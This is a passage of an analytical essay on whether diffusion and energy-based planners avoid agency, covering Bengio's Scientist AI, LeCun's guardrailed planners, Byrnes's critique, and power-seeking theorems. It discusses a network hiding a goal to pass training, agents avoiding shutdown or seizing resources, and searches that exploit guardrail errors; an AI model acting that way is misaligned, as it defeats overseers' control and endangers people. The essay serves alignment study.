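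In his talk, Bengio gave a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, a random player finds a winning line with probability 10^−200. Yet Go programs win, because training rewards winning. The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones is therefore not very reassuring unless training also provides no information about where they are, which makes C the more important quantity. According to the paper, neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small, but they couldn't establish it on their own.

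The theorem doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or interactions among several Predictors. It also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, so it misses hazards that the data don't reveal.

Its scope also excludes use inside an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that software which consults both an untrusted agent and the Predictor may be agentic as a whole. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which agentic software might propose deploying a patch and the Predictor first estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, Bengio believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The paper leaves safety cases for such agents to future work.

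### Four systems

Both accounts were written mainly with text in mind, but one can apply them to the systems at issue here.

A diffusion model trained only to denoise satisfies the basic rule, since its loss depends only on examples and noise. But if a company trains several versions and keeps the one whose pictures attract the most clicks, it has selected the model for its effects on people, which Bengio and colleagues forbid. LawZero's worry about imitation also still applies, because a denoiser trained on recordings of people pursuing goals will reproduce that goal-seeking behavior.

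Reward training usually breaks the rule. A reward from human raters depends on how the picture affects them, and a reward for a robot's success depends on what happened to the robot. A reward for small image files is harder to classify, since it depends only on the output. Porby's definition allows preferences of that kind, but LawZero's doesn't, because it requires the training to aim only at honest probabilities.

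Any criterion based only on training fails to account for guidance. Guidance doesn't change the weights, so a guided model passes whenever the unguided one does, even though guidance and reward training can target the same distribution. LawZero would treat guidance as part of the surrounding software, for which it requires explicit and audited criteria. Presumably porby would treat it as a form of conditioning, which can produce something with goals.

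An energy function fitted to data avoids agency for the same reason as the denoiser, which learns the slope of such a function. Minimizing the energy is a search, but only for the output that best fits the data. If the data are photographs, the effects of the resulting picture don't influence the search.

An energy function written as a task cost is different, because minimizing it selects actions for their outcomes. The world model that predicts those outcomes might still count as goal agnostic on its own. A commenter on porby's *FAQ* suggested that a tree-search planner could be goal agnostic if its evaluation function were left to the user. Porby mostly agreed, but warned that a bad choice of function could go poorly. By the same reasoning, a planner has no goal until someone specifies its cost.

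### What the network actually learns

The main objection is that a harmless training signal doesn't guarantee a harmless network. The loss scores outputs, and many internal algorithms can produce the same outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues warned that one of these algorithms might be a planner with its own objective. If it predicted well only to get through training, its loss could match that of a predictor with no such objective.

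Porby replies that such a goal would have to develop before the network was capable enough to hide it, and that training would weaken it the whole time because it would cause bad predictions. The most likely route he can think of is that the network learns a general-purpose search routine, uses it for a large share of its predictions, and then the routine's target changes too quickly for training to correct it. He doubts that training converges on such a routine, that its target could change so fast, and that the routine would still predict as well while doing an extra task. He has no proof, and says that evidence of goals in a system he expected to be goal agnostic would change his mind considerably. He is also less confident about heavy reinforcement learning with distant, sparse rewards, which allows many unintended goals.

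Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires a sustained pattern of false safety judgments and that, whatever causes the errors, the loss penalizes such a pattern and nothing in training favors it. They don't try to rule out a hidden planner, and they concede that a network may have beliefs it never puts into words, which an inner optimizer might use to steer safety-critical answers. Their argument is weakest where a few decisive lies would be enough to cause serious harm, because those would barely change the average loss. They require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, and they limit their claims to harms that need many errors or very large ones.

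Raymond D, commenting on the original Scientist AI proposal, argued that even without hidden goals, the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever the system's model of the world fails to match reality. Isolated mismatches probably wouldn't push events in any consistent direction, but a systematic one could. A systematic mismatch is the same kind of correlated error that makes the estimate of R uncertain.

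Only part of the defence applies to an ordinary diffusion model. Its loss constrains it closely at every noise level, as porby would want. But a network that has learned only to remove noise from pictures or trajectories can't estimate how likely its output is to cause harm, so LawZero's guardrail would need a separate model.

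## The case that energy minimization is how an agent plans

Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of energy-based AI, recommends it as the right way to build agents. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an architecture for "autonomous intelligent agents" that decide what to do by minimizing an energy. Anyone who cites him for the view that energy-based systems make no choices has misread him. He does expect these agents to be safer than ones built on language models, but not because they lack agency.

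### The 2022 design

The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. A world model predicts the state that would follow from an action. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy and compares to discomfort. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

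The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Designers write the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. For a robot, it might cover damage, overheating, a low battery and signs of pain in nearby people. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the distant future in detail. Each part is a weighted sum of several terms, and the configurator sets the weights.

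When the agent deliberates, it runs a loop:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a whole sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that the sequence would lead to.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the total stops falling.
6. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few, and the loop starts again from what the sensors now show.

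The memory stores the states and costs so that the critic can learn from them. LeCun notes that control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. In his version, the world model and part of the cost are learned.

Step 5 can use gradients. The program calculates how a small change to each action would affect the total cost, then adjusts all the actions together. This is a whole-output method much like diffusion, since the actor keeps a complete draft of the plan and revises all of it. But LeCun's actor changes the plan to lower its predicted cost, while a denoiser moves its draft toward what is typical of the training data. The world model still works step by step, predicting each state from the one before.

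The agent also has a fast mode, in which a policy maps the current state directly to an action without using the world model or the costs. LeCun suggests training this policy to copy the results of the slow loop, so that the agent can do practiced tasks without deliberating.

He prefers specifying behavior through an objective to programming it directly. An objective is easier to write, and an agent that has one can adapt when conditions change unexpectedly. Kenton and colleagues test for something close to this flexibility when they ask whether a system is an agent.

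### Task costs and guardrail costs

In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, and guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs to every state on the way. Write s[t] for the state at step t, a[t] for the action, and f for the world model, so that s[t+1] = f(s[t], a[t]). The planner then chooses a[0], …, a[T] to minimize

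task(s[T+1]) + λ · ( guard(s[1]) + … + guard(s[T+1]) )

where λ is the weight on the guardrail.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot coffee across a kitchen where someone is standing. It considers three plans, each with a task cost and a guardrail cost, which is higher the closer the cup comes to the person. The direct route has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 3. A detour has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0.5. Staying put has a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 0.

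| Guardrail weight λ | Direct route | Detour | Staying put | Chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 10 | Direct route |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 10 | Detour |
| 13 | 40 | 10.5 | 10 | Staying put |

The robot switches from the direct route to the detour at λ = 1.2, and above λ = 12 it stops delivering coffee. So a guardrail cost, as written here, discourages a plan without ruling it out, and a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. A designer could instead use a stricter rule that rejects every plan whose guardrail cost exceeds some limit, but then somebody has to choose the limit.

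The configurator might be able to weaken even an immutable guardrail. In the 2022 design, the formulas of the intrinsic cost are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights and may change them from task to task. If guardrails work the same way, lowering the weight λ would weaken a guardrail without changing its formula.

### Two ways to build an agentic system

Yann LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs, described what the startup is building in a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026. The company had raised over $1 billion by that spring, according to Brown's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A slide in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), titled "Two ways to build an agentic system", compares action prediction with planning. Action prediction, which the slide attributes to agents based on language models, maps a state to an action without imagining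 the action's effects. Planning uses a world model to predict consequences and searches for actions that accomplish a task. LeCun writes on the slide that planning is "how AMI Labs' agentic systems work".

He told the audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences is a very bad approach and might be dangerous. His recommendations to other researchers included replacing probabilistic models with energy-based ones, and reinforcement learning with model-predictive control. He would keep reinforcement learning for correcting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

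He also advised them to abandon generative models, and his slides count diffusion models among these. This makes him hard to cite in support of treating diffusion and energy minimization as one safe family. He knows the two are closely related mathematically, and he describes diffusion models in terms of energy in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). But he objects that generative models have to predict every detail of an image or video, including details that nobody could predict.

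His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor forecasts the representation of the next image, not the image itself. The encoder can therefore drop unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

### What the planners can do so far

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, built a planner of this kind for robot arms. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded movements. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts, and the training used no rewards or labels for the intended task.

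A person specifies the goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. A plan's energy is the distance between the representation the model predicts and the representation of the goal picture. The program searches for a low-energy plan using the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random actions, scores each with the world model, fits a new distribution to the best ones, and draws again from that. In a timed comparison, it drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, for a total of 8,000 before every move.

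The team tested the system in two labs that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot behavior, which is roughly the first of LeCun's two ways.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
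| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per entry, the difference between 70% and 75% is a single trial, but most of the other gaps are too large to attribute to chance. But the planner had more help than "planning" suggests. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. In the timed comparison, the planner planned only one action ahead, choosing the move that would make the scene look most like the next picture.

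That comparison was with Cosmos, a diffusion-based video generator. Assran and colleagues put it in the same loop as the world model, with the same search method and the same kind of energy. Cosmos took 4 minutes per action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it scored only a tenth as many candidates. It reached the target position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed anything. The experiment still bears directly on whether diffusion avoids agency. Cosmos generates video and has no goals in any obvious sense. The team had to fine-tune it on the robot recordings so that its videos would depend on the arm's actions. With a search around it, the fine-tuned model became part of a system that chooses actions for their effects.

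In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation this approach needs. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. They trained it separately for each of four simulated tasks, on 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes without rewards. As before, the goal is a picture and the search uses the cross-entropy method, here with 300 candidates per round and up to 30 rounds. Each plan covers 25 time steps, and the program carries out the whole plan before taking a new observation. Planning takes less than a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, an earlier planner that uses a large pretrained encoder.

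On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier method. LeWorldModel did worse than both competing methods on the easiest task, walking from one room to another through a door. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that planning is still limited to short horizons.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects and 46.2% on tasks with more distant goals, compared with 28.6% and 10.9% for earlier JEPA planners. Its model learns to generate plausible actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and then uses its world model to evaluate the sampled actions. This makes planning 32.3 times faster. A generative sampler can therefore work well with an energy-minimizing planner.

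### Search in plain sight

Hubinger and colleagues' test is whether a system runs an internal search guided by an explicit objective. This is usually hard to check in a trained network, but it is easy in V-JEPA 2-AC because a programmer could print the 8,000 candidates with their energies, and the objective is one line of code.

A language model meets the explicit-search test much less clearly. It may carry out some kind of search inside its layers, but this would be hard to show. LeCun says that "There's no search in a pure LLM", and considers this a defect, though he regards producing many answers and using a second network to pick the best one as a primitive form of search (LeCun and Manyika). So by this test, the energy-based planner is clearly an agent, while it is doubtful whether the token-by-token generator is one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if generating whole outputs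 avoided agency.

Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test gives a less clear-cut result. If somebody secretly rewired the robot arm so that left became right, V-JEPA 2-AC would keep choosing actions as if the arm still moved the old way, because its weights are frozen. The 2022 design would probably pass, since it corrects its world model by comparing predictions with what happens.

Agency is a matter of degree, and these robots have little of it. V-JEPA 2-AC plans toward a goal image it is given, and without one it has no energy to minimize. LeCun's full design is a stronger case for agency because its intrinsic costs apply whatever the task. For example, an agent with an intrinsic cost for a low battery always has a reason to keep its battery charged.

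### Controllable and safe by design

LeCun says his systems will be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." His reasoning seems to be that fine-tuning gives a language model a tendency to behave well, which an unusual prompt can overcome, whereas a planner checks every candidate plan against its guardrails before it acts. He would put guardrails at every level of a hierarchical planner, from booking a flight down to moving a foot. He also notes that a planner can prepare for the worst case instead of the average one.

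LeCun contrasts this with a calculation about language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an n-token answer is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. But the formula holds only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, and a model that notices and corrects its mistakes violates both conditions. LeCun's own planners have a similar problem, because a world model that predicts each state from the previous one also accumulates errors. Assran and colleagues give this as one reason planning over long horizons is hard.

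The most detailed criticism comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give safe motivations to AI of roughly this type. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture might work but objects that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost.

He starts with the costs that LeCun suggests for hunger, pain and curiosity. If an agent has a cost for low battery charge and predicts that people might not recharge it, one way to lower the predicted cost is to arrange things so that it can recharge without asking. Pain and curiosity lead to similar results. Deleting these three terms wouldn't help much, because almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. (Safety researchers call this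 instrumental convergence.)

LeCun also suggests costs that would make the agent sociable and kind, for instance by making it find human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant. He doesn't say how to implement them, but Byrnes guesses that people might rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network could learn to predict the ratings, and the designers could then freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines that this network might give a nearly perfect score to an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips while they thank it deliriously. He doesn't predict that exact outcome, but he thinks something of that general kind is pretty likely.

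Unlike the worry about hidden planners, this argument applies even if the network learns only what its designers intended. Byrnes is worried about the planner explicitly built into the design. In the comments, he says he considers a secret planner inside the world model unlikely in this kind of system, and that one could effectively guard against it. He also grants that LeCun's design has an advantage because the world model and the critic are separate components with known roles, so engineers can intervene on each in ways that a single large network doesn't allow.

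One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would read the agent's internal representations, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the problem of unfamiliar scenes but thought it would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge states they can't interpret. He also asked how a frozen cost could still read representations that keep changing as the agent learns, which seems to me the most awkward question for the claim that the cost is immutable.

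 The formula could stay exactly the same while the thing it measures drifted into something else.

Another commenter proposed slowing the world model's learning enough for people and their monitoring tools to keep up with the changes, perhaps leaving its higher levels unchanged for five years at a time. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests further changes to the architecture in reply to Byrnes. These proposals may well help, but they are additions to a design that LeCun claimed was already safe.

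LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes point by point. He has said on Twitter that he expects alignment to be manageable and less difficult than many people claim, but that this is speculation until there is a design for human-level AI. He has also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. That is a fair reply to people who think intelligent machines will want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer the battery example, where the agent gains control over its situation only because control lowers some other cost. In his interview with Manyika, he says he expects people to remain the "boss" of AI systems that are better than they are at solving individual problems, because people will still tell the systems what to work on. But people who choose the task still depend on the guardrails to control how the system carries it out.

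### When the search finds the model's mistakes

Even a perfectly written guardrail applies only to predicted states. Suppose the coffee robot has a fourth plan, which passes behind a counter where a child is sitting. The world model's predictions omit the child, so the plan's predicted guardrail cost is 0 and its total stays at its task cost of 1.5 whatever the value of λ. At λ = 0, the robot would take the direct route, which has a task cost of 1. Once λ exceeds about 0.17, it takes the route past the child. If the real guardrail cost is 5, the true total at λ = 2 is 11.5, which is worse than not delivering the coffee.

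So increasing the guardrail weight can't correct a guardrail cost that the model underestimates. The higher weight penalizes plans whose dangers the model predicts correctly, which makes a plan whose danger it underestimates look better by comparison. A strict limit has the same weakness, since a predicted cost of 0 satisfies any limit.

Byrnes describes this problem as adversarial, with the AI itself as the adversary, because a planner that searches for unusually low costs is also searching for places where the cost is wrongly low. He sees this happening when a learned intrinsic cost misjudges an unfamiliar scene and when the critic misjudges an unfamiliar plan. The world model is a third place where it can happen.

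How much harm this does depends on the search method. The cross-entropy method fits each new batch to the best candidates from the last one, so more and more samples will fall in a broad region of wrongly low cost. A very narrow region may do less harm, because Maes and colleagues average the 30 best candidates in each round, so one outlier has little effect. Gradient descent does no such averaging and could follow a narrow error to its lowest point.

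Existing planners already make ordinary errors. In one reaching task, V-JEPA 2-AC gave the lowest energy to a move about half as long as the correct one. Its predictions also depended on the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. These errors mattered little because the robot observed the scene again after each move and corrected itself. That works well for errors that show up gradually, but it can't prevent damage done by the first action.

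Assran and colleagues also limited each action to about 13 centimeters, because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model predicted them less reliably. This sensible precaution keeps the search where the model is reliable. The action generator in LeWAM may have a similar effect, since it proposes actions like those in its training data. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he expects the obvious ways of doing this to cripple an AI's ability to learn new things and do research. A robot that moves cups can work within a 13-centimeter limit, but it is much harder to say what the equivalent would be for a system meant to invent new materials.

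LeCun's own account of curiosity conflicts with this. He told Manyika that future systems should estimate how reliable their predictions are and, when an action's outcome is uncertain, take the action, observe the result and correct the model. He was talking about science, which does work this way, but an agent that follows this advice seeks out the situations in which its guardrail predictions are least reliable. A cautious planner would use the same estimates to avoid those situations.

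In the fast mode, a policy trained to copy the planner acts without computing the energy of its actions, so no guardrail checks them as it runs. Its safety depends only on a learned tendency to do what the guarded planner would have done, and LeCun criticizes this kind of safety in fine-tuned language models.

### What would settle it

The published tests of V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel provide little evidence about guardrails, because the search in both systems minimizes only the distance to the goal picture. LeWorldModel's goals also came from the same recorded episodes as its starting points, so they were certain to be reachable and to resemble the data. This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but it doesn't test the planner in the situations where a guardrail is most likely to fail.

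A direct experiment would be inexpensive. Experimenters could add a guardrail cost to a small planner such as LeWorldModel and run it in a simulator, which gives the true state and therefore the true number of violations. They would record the predicted and actual guardrail costs of every plan the search selects, then raise the number of candidates per round from 300 to 3,000 and 30,000 while changing nothing else. If the search exploits errors in the model, the predicted cost will keep falling while the actual cost levels off or rises. If both fall together, even with unfamiliar objects and goals far from the training data, LeCun's claim will have direct experimental support, which it now lacks.

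Repeating the test with a policy trained to copy the planner would show how much of the guardrail's effect remains when the system no longer computes its cost. The results would also need to hold for guardrails learned from human labels, since Byrnes's argument is mainly about those, and distance from a person is about as easy to specify as a safety cost can be. To test a guardrail against misleading people, the experimenters would first need an independent way to count violations, and finding one is a large part of the problem of writing the cost.

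## The case that a plan can be dangerous with no agent behind it

A system that generates plans might have no goals and still be unsafe. Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic think that most plans for achieving something extremely difficult would also do great harm, no matter what produced them. If they are right, the claim that generating whole outputs avoids agency could be true and still give little reassurance.

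### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this argument with a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines all the plans that anyone could write in an existing formal language, weighted by length, and draws one at random from those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run a human brain as fast software. He thinks that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

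He argues that a plan can't reach such a goal without acquiring a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. Because of instrumental convergence, the plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People are both resources and threats, because their bodies, food and air are usable matter and they might build a rival AI. He concludes that "the danger is in the cognitive work" and not in some special feature of agents.

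*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumors because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Cannell's argument that a failing planner produces unrealistic and therefore harmless plans does not cover this plan, which is realistic and works.

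The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that agents trying to achieve goals are the core of the problem, and that Bensinger was wrong to treat this as a misconception. A plan does need something to carry it out. But a fixed list of instructions would have to foresee every obstacle in what might be years of research, so many of the plans that work probably include building something that can react to them. A planner with no goals could therefore still produce a plan that leads to an agent being built.

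A commenter on Bensinger's post doubted that lethal plans would dominate if the only requirement is that a plan succeed. The doubt is fair because shorter plans get more weight. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight. Twenty digits of instructions for seizing resources would then cut the weight by a factor of about a million. To make up for that, the instructions would have to make success about a million times likelier or exist in about a million working versions. This is absurd for an easy goal but might be true for one that modest plans almost never reach, though nobody has shown that it is.

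### Three outcomes against one

A theorem about decisions has a similar structure. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) found that in many environments where an agent can shut down, the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutting down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the requirement that the agent act optimally with a weaker one, retargetability.

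Consider a rule that selects outcomes according to an adjustable target, such as a score for each outcome. Relabeling the target means giving the same scores to the outcomes in a different order. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some relabeling always turns a target that makes A likelier into one that makes B likelier. If n relabelings do this, and all the resulting targets are different, then over all relabelings

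(number that make B likelier) ≥ n × (number that make A likelier)

Suppose a robot can either shut down and stand idle, or stay on and end up sorting parcels, painting a fence or mapping a cave. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 to these four outcomes. A rule that picks the highest score selects shutdown in the 6 cases where idling gets the 10, and keeps the robot on in the other 18, which is three-quarters of the cases. Each of the 6 shutdown cases can be turned into three different cases where the robot stays on, by swapping the score for idling with the score for parcels, the fence or the cave, and 6 × 3 = 18.

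Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for many other rules, including some that barely optimize. Applied to the robot, a few of them give these counts:

| Selection rule | Shutdown likelier | Staying on likelier | Equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Best of ten random draws | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Random choice among scores of 5 or more | 0 | 12 | 12 |
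| Random choice among all four | 0 | 24 | 0 |

### Selecting whole trajectories

The definition of retargetability doesn't refer to time. Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a state, an object or an entire trajectory, so the theorem can apply to a planner that picks among finished trajectories. It also covers guidance in the simple case where the base model makes every outcome equally probable. With strength w = 1/T, the guidance formula is then the same as one of their rules, under which each outcome's probability is proportional to exp(score/T).

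The result is, if anything, more worrying for planners that judge whole trajectories. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps. Suppose the player dies unless its first move is down. A rule that scores the five possible first moves for their own sake picks a fatal move under four relabelings in five. A rule that scores the final screen usually keeps the player alive, because staying alive makes far more screens reachable. They consider retargetability over actions less concerning than over final outcomes, though also less useful.

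They speculate that more capable methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so changing its reward could not have sent it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, could probably be redirected this way.

The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the selection rule is retargetable and that the larger set of outcomes contains relabeled copies of the smaller one. It counts relabelings equally and doesn't give their probabilities. Avoiding shutdown is also far less harmful than killing everyone. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world.

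A commenter on Turner's post about the paper found another problem. Comparisons over "most relabelings" can run in a circle, as majority votes can. One option can beat a second under two relabelings in three, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first. The commenter thought the main results probably avoid such circles, but these comparisons can't always rank options from best to worst.

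### Planning tools that someone later connects

Even a planner that shows its plans only to careful people could make other systems more dangerous. Many people once expected the first goal-seeking AIs to be weak planners with about as much influence as an ordinary person, which would have given everyone time to learn from early mistakes. If strong planning tools come first, the first system with goals can query them. This is called a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers accumulate before anyone has the software to exploit them.

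On this argument, improving a harmless tool can make things worse. Suppose safety research raises a tool's plans from slightly below human level to slightly above it. People could already plan at human level, so they gain only the part of the improvement above that, while an agent that couldn't plan by itself gains all of it. Some people conclude that developers should build agents sooner, while the tools are still weak.

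That conclusion seems too strong, because weak agents also do damage and building them speeds up the work on stronger ones. The overhang also depends on a long gap between having the tool and connecting it to action. Developers soon turned language models into agents, which supports the prediction that someone will connect the tools but also means that less capability piled up unused. A diffusion planner is even easier to connect than a language model, since its output is already a list of movements.

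### What a real generator draws from

Bensinger claims that machine learning is on track to produce plans more like random ones than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people can usually trust plans because the plans are weak or because human brains made them, and he expects neither reason to hold for advanced AI.

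In the comments on the post, the researcher Quintin Pope replied that any planning process can be described as random sampling from some distribution. The argument therefore needs a claim about which distribution training produces and how it differs from the human one. Another commenter thought it was enough that the two differ at all. Pope answered that people also learn in different ways without all being in conflict with each other, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like ways of learning. Pope's basic objection seems right, since a diffusion planner trained on recordings of people samples from a very different set of plans than the set of all plans that would work.

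Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is a small piece of evidence that a language model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but it doesn't show what the model would produce if ordinary plans kept failing.

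How likely a working plan is to be harmful depends on how hard the goal is for the generator. Suppose that out of every 100 million plans it draws, 100 would achieve the goal and do great harm. If the goal is easy, perhaps 10 million harmless plans would achieve it too, so only about one working plan in 100,000 is harmful. If the goal is so hard that just one harmless plan in 100 million achieves it, about 99% of the working plans are harmful. The generator is the same in both cases and almost never produces a harmful plan that works, but someone who keeps drawing until a plan works will almost certainly get a harmful one if the goal is that hard.

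The guidance strength, w, matters in a similar way. Suppose the robots in the four-outcome robot's recordings nearly always stop when told to, so the base model gives idling a probability of 97% and each other outcome 1%. Guidance adds a reward of 1 for the target outcome. If the target is the cave, idling remains more likely than all the other outcomes combined until w reaches about 4.6. Below that strength, the planner isn't retargetable away from shutdown and the theorem doesn't apply. Above it, three of the four targets again lead away from shutdown, despite the recordings.

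Bensinger himself doubts that imitation would keep plans human-like, because a system doesn't have to be human to model humans well, just as it doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds. His argument is a reason to distrust the model on unfamiliar tasks, but not evidence that its plans would be lethal.

### Reading the plan first

In the thought experiment, somebody presses a button without knowing what the plan contains. In practice, people could read the plan first, and Drexler's separation of proposing from acting relies on their doing so. Reading helps more if the planner has no goals, because then it wouldn't try to hide harmful steps from reviewers, and a step such as infecting everyone with tumors would be visible in the plan.

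Suppose the reviewers catch 99% of harmful plans and approve every harmless one. For the easy goal, the share of harmful plans among those approved falls to about one in 10 million. For the hard goal, about half the approved plans are harmful. Reviewers may also do worse on hard goals, since a plan for something no human knows how to do probably contains steps that no human fully understands. A robot that replans several times a second leaves no time for review.

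### Which targets training produces

Counting relabelings makes sense for someone who knows nothing about a system's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this assumption of ignorance explicit by drawing an agent's goals at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. But developers know something about a system's goals because they choose its training data and rewards.

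Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make robbery the better choice, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that a crime comes out best, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

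He also shows that the count is easy to change by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the robot had nine such states instead of standing idle, and the same three outcomes for staying on, a maximizer would choose Dreamland three times in four. If we accept this result, adding harmless states is an easy fix for the danger. One could object that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, but that would mean the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

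Part of the argument still holds despite this. Tarsney considers cases where one choice gives an agent all the options of another and some extra ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the larger set, and showing this doesn't require counting relabeled copies. Staying on roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that stays on can usually still do nothing, which is all a shut-down agent can do. But the probability may be only slightly above one half, and Tarsney says that in real choices one set of options rarely contains the other so completely. He expects power-seeking to be easier to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

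Training may also leave open whether the target favors shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), consider an agent that can shut down in a new situation. They show that, under certain assumptions, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to changes none of the rewards it received in training. The training rewards therefore can't rule out a target that leads away from shutdown. Thorstad would answer that a capable system generalizes sensibly from what it has learned, and rewards alone don't determine how it generalizes. Developers could narrow the gap for a diffusion planner by including many recordings of robots that shut down when told to in its training data, but there are no recordings of a task that nobody has ever accomplished.

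## Is denoising itself a sequence of decisions?

Whether a plan is dangerous is a separate question from whether the sampler that produces it is choosing anything, since a plan can be dangerous without an agent behind it. An ordinary image generator has no task cost to minimize, and one could argue that it makes no choices while it runs. That view holds only if there is a real difference between choosing an output whole and choosing it in steps.

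### Four routes

A walker passes two junctions, choosing A or B at the first and a or b at the second. Each of the four routes has a reward, and a program has to pick routes with probability proportional to exp(reward). This is the energy formula with reward in place of negative energy. Suppose exp(reward) is 1 for Aa, 5 for Ab, 2 for Ba and 2 for Bb, so the weights add up to 10.

One program lists the complete routes and draws one of them, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Another program takes the junctions in order. At the first junction it adds up the weights beyond each branch, 6 for A and 4 for B, so it picks A with probability 0.6. After A, it picks b with probability 5/6. It therefore takes Ab with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, as in the first program, and the probabilities of the other three routes also match.

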